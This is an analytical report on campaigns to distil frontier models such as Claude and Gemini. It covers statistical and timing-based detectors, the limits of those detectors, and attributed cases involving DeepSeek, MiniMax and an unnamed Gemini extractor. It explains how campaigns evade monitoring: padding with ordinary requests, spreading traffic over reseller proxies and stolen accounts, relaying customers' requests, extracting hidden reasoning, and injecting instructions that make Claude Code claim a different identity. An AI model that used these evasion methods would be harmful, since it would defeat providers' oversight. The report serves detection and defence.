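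| Traffic added to an ordinary week | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Campaign using a mathematics dataset | 86% | 100% |
| Same campaign, half padded with ordinary requests | 0% | 57% |
| Real users' requests, weighted towards mathematics | 0% | 4% |
| Innocent customer running a mathematics benchmark from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% |
| Innocent customer running it from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% |

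Hollowed selection improves on the two-scale test, which padding defeated completely. But neither method can distinguish a distiller from a customer running a benchmark. Both detect a coordinated change of topic, as Khilar acknowledges, and someone has to investigate why the topic changed.

The tests were also much easier than a provider's actual problem. Campaigns made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, he found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the target. When a campaign grew slowly during the weeks used to set the thresholds, hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, because the detector came to treat the campaign's traffic as normal.

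A provider that wants fewer false alarms also has to wait longer. The two-scale test typically raised its first alarm on the dataset campaign within a week, but a provider acting on single weekly alarms would often be wrong. In tests on the later weeks, a quarter of the runs without a campaign produced an alarm within 16 weeks. A stricter version, which kept the probability of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, took three weeks to detect the campaign. Khilar estimated how much the attacker gained from the delay by training a small student model on the same material. The student had gained 8.8 percentage points on a mathematics test by the end of the first week and 12.7 by the end of the third.

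### The price of hiding

Hiding a campaign makes it less effective, because requests that serve only to disguise it teach the student model little. Khilar's student model had 360 million parameters and answered 3.5% of the test questions correctly before training. After 3,000 requests from the undisguised campaign, its score rose by 10.4 points. The largest gain from a campaign that escaped every detector was 4.4 points.

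This gives providers little reassurance, because the difference was measured on one very small student with a test of 400 problems, and it applies only to a skill that the student lacks. A student that already had some mathematical ability gained 9.8 points from just 100 requests, and disguised requests worked as well as obvious ones. A lab with a strong base model may need no more than the 1,000 examples that sufficed in *s1*, and could perhaps collect them without looking unusual. Hiding would presumably be more expensive if the lab wanted a skill that needs hundreds of thousands of examples, such as programming.

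Khilar also calculates how many useful requests a campaign can conceal from an ideal monitor, one that knows exactly what ordinary traffic looks like and which accounts to watch. Let p be the share of ordinary requests that would be useful to the lab, n the number of requests the campaign sends, and α the false alarm rate the provider accepts. The campaign can send about pn useful requests without standing out at all, because ordinary users would send as many. Beyond that, it can add about

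√(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α))

In WildChat, 1.48% of requests concerned the relevant kind of mathematics. At that rate, an ordinary group sending 1,640 requests a week would send about 291 such requests over twelve weeks. A campaign with the same traffic could send about 51 more without standing out. Four times as much traffic would only double that excess. These figures assume that the provider has perfect knowledge of ordinary traffic. Real providers don't, so real campaigns can send more than this without being noticed.

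Any detector that relies on requests alone is also limited. Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks, some group of innocent users behaves exactly like the campaign. Khilar shows that a test with a false alarm rate of α can then catch the campaign in at most a fraction α/π of weeks. If such a group appears in 10% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1%, the test can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time.

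The test cannot distinguish a week with the campaign from an innocent week that contains the lookalike group. False alarms can occur in only 1% of innocent weeks. If they all fall in the 10% that contain lookalikes, the test raises an alarm in one in ten of those weeks, so it can detect the campaign in at most one week in ten. This result assumes that the match is exact, that the lookalike group is independent of the week's other traffic, and that the provider has only the requests to examine. If lookalikes appear in 1% of weeks or fewer, the formula no longer limits the test. The limit also doesn't apply if the provider finds something outside the requests that separates the two groups.

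### Linking accounts by timing

The time of each request is one such source of information. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, looks at when requests arrive and when the model finishes answering them. Campaign software typically has a fixed number of workers, the processes that send requests. Each worker waits for an answer before it sends another request, possibly from a different account. If eight workers share 40 accounts, no more than eight accounts are ever busy at once, and the number stays close to eight. Among 40 unrelated customers it would rise and fall much more. Khilar measures the difference with the ratio

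R = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances for the individual accounts

R is about 1 when accounts act independently. It is lower when they take turns, because one becomes busy as another becomes idle, and higher when they are busy at the same time.

This method works best when the provider already has a few suspects. Given 20% of a group's accounts, Khilar's software ranked the rest within 20 minutes, both on a test system and among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts in records from a commercial service. It ranked a randomly chosen account from the group above a randomly chosen outside account 92% to 100% of the time, depending on how the group divided its work. Khilar's two-scale test could supply the suspects, since it had identified 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts and its identifications were almost always correct. Without any suspects, a search of the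 commercial records failed to find the groups he had planted there.

Khilar included a legitimate company that spread its work across ten of its own accounts, and its timing looked exactly like a campaign's. Some ways of dividing work among accounts also leave no timing pattern. They do not slow a campaign when the provider's usage limits are loose, but when the limits were tight and the campaign could run few requests at once, they cut its throughput to between 55% and 61%.

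A provider can test for a campaign by slowing suspected accounts at random times and checking whether other accounts take over their work. In Khilar's simulations, this detected every campaign that reassigned the delayed requests, but it also flagged innocent teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. The full test took twelve weeks.

### When the requests come from real users

A lab with its own customers has a ready supply of natural requests. For example, Anthropic says that Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company that develops the MiMo models, saved its users' conversations and coding sessions with MiMo, then sent them to Claude to produce training data. Many of the users had reached MiMo through model-routing services popular in the United States and Europe, and their conversations covered at least a dozen languages.

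Anthropic counted more than 400,000 requests to Claude over 20 days in March and April 2026, sent through proxy services and more than 1,500 accounts. It suspects that Xiaomi offered and later extended a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro partly to gather developers' conversations for the campaign. Most of the requests began just as the trial was ending. That timing fits the explanation, but a company might also offer a free trial to attract customers and only later decide to use the conversations.

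An average account in this campaign sent about 270 requests. At 0.02 nats each, they would raise the odds from 1:999 to only about 1:5, so a provider that judged each account separately would not reach its target. Together, the accounts sent about 20,000 requests a day and would have reached the required 575 in roughly 40 minutes. Even 0.02 may be too high for conversations that real developers wrote, but Xiaomi also gave Claude less natural work, in a combination few ordinary customers need. According to Anthropic, it had Claude reconstruct the software environments in which users had been working, invent both sides of conversations between a developer and a model, and grade answers.

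Rerouting customers' live requests can be even harder to detect. In one ten-day episode that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, each account sent about six requests a day. At that rate, an account would take more than three months to send 575 requests. Khilar considers such relays the hardest case for any detector that uses only requests, though he did not simulate one. However, an account that carries many people's conversations might jump between unrelated projects in a way that no individual would.

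A lab that buys transcripts saved by a proxy operator doesn't need to send the provider any requests. The people who wrote the original requests wanted the answers for their own purposes, so their requests contain no evidence of distillation. D is therefore zero, and the formula for n has no finite answer. The provider may still detect the unauthorised reselling, for example from payment details or network addresses, but that would not reveal who later bought the transcripts. Anthropic may have found out about SenseTime's purchases because SenseTime also used Claude to build its distillation pipeline.

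A lab can also run the reseller itself. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to the lab. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created the service to collect conversations for training. The choice of models is some evidence for this, but a reseller interested only in profit might make the same choice, since customers in China can already buy Chinese models directly.

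Purchased transcripts also make the detection lag hard to define. A proxy may have saved a conversation months before any lab decided to buy it, when the only misconduct was reselling access. Even if the provider shuts down the proxy the next day, its operator still has the transcript and can sell it to several labs.

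## DeepSeek: suspicion in early 2025, official attribution in 2026

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025, and within days OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether it had learned from OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI took almost 13 months to set out its accusations in a letter to Congress, and US security agencies took nearly 20 months to issue a joint attribution. By then the accusations had grown from the use of OpenAI's outputs in one model to the collection of outputs from four American developers.

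### The inquiry of January 2025

OpenAI and its partner Microsoft opened their inquiry shortly after R1 came out, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). Bloomberg's original story, in January 2025, cited unnamed sources who said that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they thought might be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI said soon after R1's release that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and DeepSeek was one of the companies it investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

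If Bloomberg's sources were right, someone noticed the activity while it was going on, before DeepSeek had released V3 or R1, which it built from V3. The long delay came afterwards, between noticing suspicious accounts and saying with confidence whose they were. OpenAI was cautious at first, examining evidence that DeepSeek "may have" improperly distilled its models, in the words of a CNN report relayed by Antena 3's *Anthropic acuză trei unicorni tech din China că au „distilat” ilegal capabilități*.

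Others were less careful. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News in 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation from OpenAI's models. A year later John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". In written testimony to the same committee in April 2026, the policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. He added that a DeepSeek paper had described using external data. However, external data need not mean a competitor's outputs. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* pointed out that, by late February 2026, OpenAI had still not explained its accusation in detail.

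### OpenAI's letter to Congress

In its letter to the Select Committee, dated 12 February 2026, OpenAI was firmer about who was responsible. It described accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, rather than people who might be linked to DeepSeek. OpenAI had seen these users develop ways around its access restrictions, including using third-party routers (services that forward requests to many models) to hide where requests came from. According to the passages Just Security quoted, DeepSeek employees had also written code to collect outputs from US models automatically for distillation.

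APIs are designed for programs to send requests, so automatic collection is not suspicious by itself. The accusation therefore depends on the purpose of the code, which OpenAI did not publish. OpenAI may have learned that purpose because the employees used its models to write the code, which would have put both the code and their instructions in its logs.

Other parts of the letter were about Chinese companies in general. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that these companies relied on networks of unauthorised resellers, and that Chinese actors had progressed from extracting reasoning traces to longer pipelines that also generate synthetic data, clean it and train models on preferences between answers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, attributed the use of resellers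 to DeepSeek specifically in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), but evidence that Chinese labs in general use resellers does not show that DeepSeek does.

### How Anthropic traced the accounts

Eleven days after OpenAI's letter, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. This was under 1% of the 16 million exchanges it attributed to three Chinese labs that day. Anthropic gave no start or end date, so nobody outside the company can work out how long detection took. It described some of its evidence and said it had high confidence in the attribution.

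Part of that evidence, the synchronised timing and shared payment methods, links the accounts to one another. Synchronised traffic is good evidence that one piece of software sent the requests, but it does not show who ran the software, because a reseller that spreads its customers' requests over a pool of accounts could produce the same pattern.

Shared payment methods can be more informative than timing, since the cardholder may be an employee or a company. However, Anthropic did not say whose names were on the payments. If a reseller paid with stolen cards, the cardholders are victims of the fraud.

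The attribution appears to rest mainly on request metadata, which is the information that accompanies a prompt, such as the network address it came from, the software that sent it and any identifiers for the user. Anthropic says that it used this metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It did not say which details identified them, presumably because DeepSeek would then have removed them. Such evidence may be harder to find in future. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), citing the agencies' advisory, reports that operators now strip identifying information from their requests.

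A link to a named researcher is much stronger evidence than a shared network address. It still doesn't prove that DeepSeek's management ordered the work, although a researcher would have little private use for 150,000 exchanges of this kind. Someone could forge an identifier to implicate DeepSeek, but a distiller trying to go unnoticed would have no obvious reason to.

The count is less certain than the link to DeepSeek. Suppose Anthropic used metadata to identify the researchers behind 5 of 50 accounts. It could then attribute the other 45 only because their timing and payments connected them to the first 5. If all 50 belonged to a reseller, some of their traffic could have come from the reseller's other customers. Anthropic found this kind of mixed traffic in a pool that Alibaba shared with DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

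The prompts are better evidence of the campaign's purpose than of who ran it. In some, the operators asked Claude to grade work against rubrics, and in others to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. A customer who wants only the answer rarely needs either. In another group, they asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. This suggests a developer that must satisfy Chinese censors, but every Chinese lab with a public chatbot has to do that.

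Other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms also helped Anthropic in some of the three cases, though Anthropic did not say whether DeepSeek's was one of them. Just Security treats OpenAI's letter as corroboration. The letter supports the claim that DeepSeek employees were reaching American models by concealed routes, but not the figure of 150,000 or any claim about what DeepSeek did with the responses. If OpenAI and Anthropic had already shared information, their findings are less independent than they appear.

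### July 2026 and deterrence

Anthropic next reported more than 12.1 million exchanges attributable to DeepSeek in 14 days of July 2026, or about 860,000 a day. At that rate, DeepSeek would have matched its February total in a little over four hours. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the February total covers a period of unknown length. Anthropic had also strengthened its classifiers since February, so it may have caught activity it would previously have missed.

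According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also obtained many of its requests from its own customers. It checked whether they were using coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and secretly forwarded selected customers' requests to Claude Opus. Those customers received Claude's responses instead of DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek collected the exchanges for training. It also extracted reasoning that Claude would otherwise have summarised. Anthropic did not explain how it knew about the check, which presumably ran on DeepSeek's own servers.

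Coding tools are an obvious choice for this. Their requests contain a developer's files, instructions and test results, so the exchanges show a model working through a long, realistic task. But DeepSeek may not have trained on every exchange that served a customer, and Anthropic did not say how many of the 12.1 million were used for training and how many only served customers.

The forwarded requests contained material that their senders were unlikely to have knowingly given to an American company. Anthropic found the internal plans of a Chinese technology company's main AI programme, working credentials for a Russian government database, and a tool that engineers were building for a Chinese police bureau to compare people's movements with police records. This supports the claim that the users thought they were using another model, since Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia.

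By July, OpenAI and Microsoft had banned accounts, OpenAI had written to Congress, and Anthropic had announced that it could trace the activity to individual researchers. On 24 April, the State Department had also cabled its posts worldwide, telling diplomats to raise the alleged theft by DeepSeek and other companies with foreign governments, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). If Anthropic's figures are right, none of this stopped DeepSeek. OpenAI had similarly told Congress in February that distillation had persisted and become more sophisticated despite its attempts to remove users who broke its terms.

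In a memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had suggested another reason for labs to give up distillation. He argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as detection methods improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). DeepSeek had evidently not given up distillation by July.

But the measures taken up to then did DeepSeek little harm. A lab can replace banned accounts through a reseller, and bad publicity in Washington may not lose it many customers. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions in July, after that month's activity had started or only shortly before. The July figures are therefore weak evidence of whether serious penalties would work, and nobody knows how much DeepSeek would have collected if its accusers had kept quiet.

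The findings were at least published much sooner this time. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) covered them by 11 September, no more than about ten weeks after the 14-day period began.

### The advisory as an attribution

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. They stated that DeepSeek had conducted an organised distillation campaign since at least late 2024. Their entry on DeepSeek lists twelve American models that the company allegedly distilled and nine kinds of ability it wanted, from legal work to creative writing. The agencies do not give a number of exchanges or accounts in the entry, or explain how they know any of this.

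The twelve models come from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. No provider could have compiled the list from its own logs, so the agencies probably combined reports from several companies or had their own source, perhaps intelligence they could not publish. The public cannot tell which they did. The advisory would be strong corroboration of the companies' claims if the agencies had an independent source, but it adds much less if they mainly collected what the companies had told them.

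The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government, which they said was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* noted that they did not claim the government directed the campaigns. The agencies were bolder about distillation, which they called the "critical core" of model development at the six companies they named. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can collect a great deal of material that does little to improve its models.

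The advisory also calls DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek calculated the figure in its technical report on V3 by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by $2 an hour. The figure is incomplete, as the agencies say, but DeepSeek disclosed in the same report that it covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

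Buying the outputs would probably not have added much to the $5.6 million. OpenAI charged about $10 per million tokens for GPT-4o's output in late 2024, so even ten billion tokens would have cost around $100,000, less than 2% of that figure. The agencies have a better case if the "true cost" includes what American developers spent on building the teacher models, money DeepSeek would not have had to spend.

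### Models that came out too late

According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek distilled the twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The release dates do not fit that description. The table gives each model's public release date and the first version of R1 or V3 that DeepSeek released afterwards.

| Model in the advisory | Available from | Next version of R1 or V3 |
|---|---|---|
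| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
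| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not the names of OpenAI models. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Either way, at least nine of the twelve models, including every Claude, Gemini and Grok model on the list, came out after the original R1, so DeepSeek cannot have used those models to train it.

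Later versions of R1 and V3 resolve part of the problem. The R1 update of May 2025 could have used Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, and FDD mentions that some developers suspected at the time that DeepSeek had drawn on Gemini. V3.1 could have used Grok 4. It is less likely to have used Opus 4.1 or GPT-5, released only about two weeks earlier, but V3.2 could have used both. V3.2 could also have used Sonnet 4.5, although DeepSeek released an experimental version of V3.2 the same day Sonnet 4.5 came out. If "R1 and V3" means two model families updated until the end of 2025, every entry on the list is possible.

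Even on that reading, the dates of the campaign are still wrong. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek cannot have distilled them by the middle of the year. The agencies most likely merged findings from different periods under one heading, or wrote "mid-2025" instead of "late 2025". The error doesn't refute the claim that DeepSeek distilled the models, but it is surprising in a document meant to establish who did what and when.

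Of the models listed in the advisory, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly GPT-4o mini came out early enough to have been used for the original R1, and none of them is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model available in late 2024, would be the obvious candidate for a source of R1's reasoning, but the agencies do not list it. News coverage has tended not to separate the listed models that could have been used for R1 from those that came out too late. Engadget, for example, wrote that DeepSeek had used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models to train models including the R1 of early 2025.

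### DeepSeek's replies and Beijing's

DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's accusations by late February 2026, according to CNN's report in Antena 3. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies named in the September advisory had responded to requests for comment. DeepSeek's most direct answer came earlier, in the peer-review exchanges that *Nature* published with its R1 paper in September 2025. The researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly, but said they had not intentionally added such material in the final phase of pretraining.

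This denial covers only the original R1 and OpenAI, so it leaves open whether DeepSeek trained later versions on outputs from Claude or Gemini. It could also be consistent with the agencies' claims about GPT-4o, if DeepSeek used that model for writing or general questions rather than reasoning. The referees could examine DeepSeek's account of its methods but not everything its employees had collected.

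The Chinese government has replied more forcefully than the company. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the advisory an attack on China's progress in AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). On 9 September the Commerce Ministry said the allegations had no basis in fact or law, in a statement translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry called distillation a common practice and accused some US companies of imposing unfair terms on users, such as broad geographic restrictions. It did not discuss the evidence against DeepSeek or any other company.

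The ministry also accused the United States of double standards, noting that American developers distil Chinese models. However, DeepSeek's licence for R1 lets anyone train other models on its outputs, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on theirs. The charge is stronger where American companies have used material without permission. According to Engadget, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how DeepSeek's conduct differed from their own use of other people's work, and none had replied by publication.

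## MiniMax and Gemini: campaigns noticed while still running

In February 2026, Google and Anthropic each described a campaign they had noticed while it was still running. Google said it had recognised an attempt to extract Gemini's reasoning "in real time". Anthropic said it had detected MiniMax collecting data from Claude before MiniMax released the model it was training. Google was timing its detection against the arrival of the requests, while Anthropic was timing its own against the release of the student model.

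A provider can detect a campaign long before the student's release and still be too late to limit what the lab collects. In the invented campaign described earlier, detection came five months before the release but three weeks after the lab had all the data it needed. The lab also controls the release date. If it postpones the launch by a month, the provider appears to have detected the campaign a month sooner, although it has kept no additional data from the lab. To keep a capability from the student, the provider has to act before the lab has collected a substantial part of the data it needs.

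### What Anthropic saw

MiniMax is a Shanghai developer that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, about four-fifths of the total for the three labs Anthropic accused on 23 February. The requests concerned the use and coordination of software tools, as well as agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job over many steps.

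Anthropic based the attribution on request metadata and "infrastructure indicators", which probably means details of the servers and networks involved. It also found that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product roadmap. Anthropic claimed to have traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual employees, but it did not claim this for MiniMax.

The roadmap is fairly weak evidence by itself. MiniMax released coding models in October, December and February, seven or eight weeks apart, so a surge of coding requests at almost any time that winter would have come shortly before one of its launches. Moonshot released models with similar strengths in November and January, so the same surge might have fitted its schedule too. A closer match, such as a change of subject in the requests just before a change in MiniMax's plans, would be more convincing. Anthropic has not published the dates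 needed to check for one.

Anthropic released a new Claude model while the campaign was running, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to capture the new model's capabilities. Many legitimate customers also switch to a new model on its first day, so the speed alone does not point to distillation. If accounts that had looked unrelated all switched together, that would be good evidence of central control, but Anthropic did not say whether they did.

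The switch shows that a lab may start collecting again when a better teacher is released, even if it already has enough from the old one. A provider that missed the first months of a campaign can therefore still keep the lab away from its newest model. But ordinary customers also change their habits when a new model is released, which makes a campaign harder to pick out.

### Which model MiniMax was training

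Anthropic did not name the student model or the new Claude model. It said it had followed the campaign through to the student's launch, so MiniMax must have released the student by 23 February. Three MiniMax coding models fit this description.

| Possible student | Released | Claude models released shortly before | Days from release to Anthropic's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 27 October 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Haiku 4.5 (15 October) | 119 |
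| M2.1 | 23 December 2025 | Opus 4.5 (24 November) | 62 |
| M2.5 | 12 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 February) | 11 |

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax distilled Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 to improve "its M2 model". They list Gemini 3 Pro among the distilled models, but Google released it on 18 November, three weeks after M2. The original M2 cannot have been trained on its outputs, so the agencies presumably use "M2" for later versions as well.

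M2.1 fits the agencies' description a little better. For MiniMax, they list Claude Sonnet 4 and an unspecified "Claude Opus" but not Sonnet 4.5, the most likely new model if the student was M2. Opus 4.5 came out a month before M2.1, so MiniMax would have had some time to use its outputs. M2.5 is also possible, since MiniMax could have spent longer on Opus 4.5's outputs. The agencies may also have been describing several campaigns, with Anthropic's 13 million exchanges coming from only one of them.

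If the student was M2 or M2.1, developers had been using it for two to four months before Anthropic publicly accused MiniMax. MiniMax had published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so users could keep their copies whatever happened next.

According to the agencies, MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. If Anthropic's total includes that work, MiniMax may not have intended to train on some of the 13 million exchanges. The agencies also say that MiniMax inserted instructions designed to make Claude Code behave as though it were a MiniMax product. They do not explain why, but one possible reason is that a student trained on replies that mention Claude may call itself Claude. The instructions presumably mentioned MiniMax, which would have made attribution easier.

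### How much MiniMax collected after detection

Anthropic has not said when it detected the campaign or when it cut off MiniMax's access. It is therefore unclear whether most of the 13 million exchanges took place before or after Anthropic detected the campaign.

Suppose Anthropic noticed the campaign when MiniMax had completed 5% of its 13 million exchanges. MiniMax would already have had 650,000, slightly more than the number of reasoning examples DeepSeek used to train its small students. It would then have collected another 12.35 million. Even if only one in ten of the 13 million were usable, MiniMax would have had 1.3 million examples, more than the largest of the open datasets described earlier.

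Anthropic may have recognised only a few accounts at first and found the others later by searching its logs, in which case the total includes exchanges it could not have stopped at the time. It may also have let known accounts continue to try to find other accounts or the organisation behind them, since banning them would have alerted the operator.

However, the distiller keeps collecting data while the provider watches. If MiniMax's exchanges were spread evenly over three months, each extra day of observation would have given it about 144,000 more exchanges.

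### MiniMax's response

MiniMax has not publicly answered the details of the accusation, despite requests from news outlets. *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*, Lv and Zhang's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, includes no statement from the company.

Others have rejected Anthropic's claims in general terms. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, as saying the allegations were meant to hold back China's technology. Tian was commenting mainly on a later accusation against Alibaba, and Anthropic has since accused SenseTime too.

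MiniMax's shares rose 5.5% on the morning after Anthropic's announcement, according to Lv and Zhang, having fallen by more than 13% the day before. Shares in Zhipu, which Anthropic had not accused that day, rose by almost 16%, so the movement probably had little to do with distillation. Still, the accusation caused no obvious loss that would discourage other labs.

### Gemini's reasoning traces

Google disclosed a much smaller campaign. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February, describes more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The questions covered a wide range of tasks, which Google took as a sign that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems had recognised the attack in real time, reduced the risk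 and protected the reasoning traces.

Google did not say how many prompts had arrived before its systems recognised the attack. "Real time" could mean that the systems identified each prompt on arrival and withheld the trace but left the account open. The sender could then have reached 100,000 prompts while receiving only answers and summaries. Google might instead have recognised the campaign partway through and counted the earlier prompts afterwards. It also said only that it had "lowered the risk", not that no trace got out.

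This kind of campaign is easier to recognise than MiniMax's, because even a single request for hidden reasoning can be suspicious. If each prompt to Gemini carried 2 nats of evidence, the provider in the earlier example would need about six prompts instead of 575. But we can infer little from Google's success about campaigns that collect only ordinary answers.

The 100,000 prompts amount to less than 1% of MiniMax's exchanges, but the OpenThoughts experiments showed that this many examples can greatly improve a small student model if they include the full reasoning traces. If the traces stayed hidden, Google prevented most of the harm even though it received all the prompts.

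Google's interface previously returned Gemini's reasoning traces to users, and *s1*, a paper published in January 2025, used traces collected that way.

Android Authority reported that Google had also blocked the accounts associated with the campaign and strengthened its safeguards, but Google did not explain what it had changed. Google mentioned real-time defences that can make outputs less useful for training a student model, but did not say whether it had used them in this case. No outsider has confirmed Google's version of events. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) described Google's publication as a "self-assessment" that cast the company as both victim and hero.

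### A campaign without a name

Google attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world but, according to Android Authority, declined to identify suspects. Neither the campaign's size nor its choice of languages does much to identify who ran it. Either a university group or a company could send 100,000 prompts, and labs in many countries want models that reason well in languages other than English.

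Some news reports did attribute the activity. eWeek's *Hackers Try to Clone Google's Gemini With 100,000+ AI Probes* said that Google had linked it to actors in countries including North Korea, Russia and China. Google's own publication did discuss state-backed groups from those countries, but for other misuse, such as phishing and reconnaissance. Google said it had not seen government-backed hacking groups attack its models directly. eWeek seems to have combined two separate findings.

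Fortune (2026) also overstated Anthropic's accusation, writing that the three labs had allegedly violated "corporate law". Anthropic had cited its terms of service and regional restrictions.

The American agencies later said that MiniMax had taken reasoning from Gemini models in late 2025. That overlaps with the period Google's publication mainly covers, but it does not show that MiniMax sent the 100,000 prompts. The agencies also list Gemini models among the teacher models for DeepSeek and Moonshot, and nobody has published evidence connecting any of the three companies to Google's case.

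### What the early warnings achieved

The two providers reported different kinds of success.

| | MiniMax and Claude | Unnamed sender and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Published volume | More than 13 million exchanges | More than 100,000 prompts |
| Main target | Coding and tool use | Full reasoning traces |
| Point of detection | Before the student's release | "In real time" |
| Data withheld | None reported | Reasoning traces, according to Google |
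| Organisation named | MiniMax | None |

Noticing the campaign while it was still running mainly gave Anthropic information. It saw which capabilities MiniMax wanted and how quickly MiniMax reacted to a new model, and it could compare the requests with the product that followed. It did not claim to have altered any responses, and in February it said it was still developing safeguards of that kind. Anthropic must eventually have stopped at least some of the accounts, but without a date nobody can estimate how many exchanges it prevented.

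Intelligence about a campaign can still protect other companies if they receive it in time. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. If it recognised MiniMax's campaign in late 2025, a prompt warning might have helped Google, whose models the agencies say MiniMax was distilling at about the same time. Anthropic has not said when it began sharing what it knew about MiniMax.

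If Google's account is accurate, it withheld the most useful part of its outputs. It could do this without identifying the sender, so it did not need to let the campaign run while it investigated. However, other providers learn less about whom to watch for from a public report that names no one. Hultquist (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, expected extraction attempts to spread from the leading labs to other organisations that offer models, and advised those organisations to monitor their interfaces. Many of them will have smaller security teams than Google's.

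Even an early block may not end a campaign. The agencies say Chinese labs use software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. The reseller that Anthropic accuses MiniMax of running would also let the lab keep gathering conversations with Claude after losing its own accounts.

Larger campaigns against Gemini followed. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a Japanese article on Google's September threat report, describes one that used more than 100 million prompts, about 1,000 times as many as in the February case. Its operators spread the prompts across proxies and thousands of stolen credentials or fraudulent accounts.

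Some of the demand may have come from labs that had lost access to other models. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, reports that Chinese developers turned to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. If that is right, the crackdown made Claude and GPT harder to distil but shifted some of the distillation to Gemini.

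## Alibaba: the largest reported volumes

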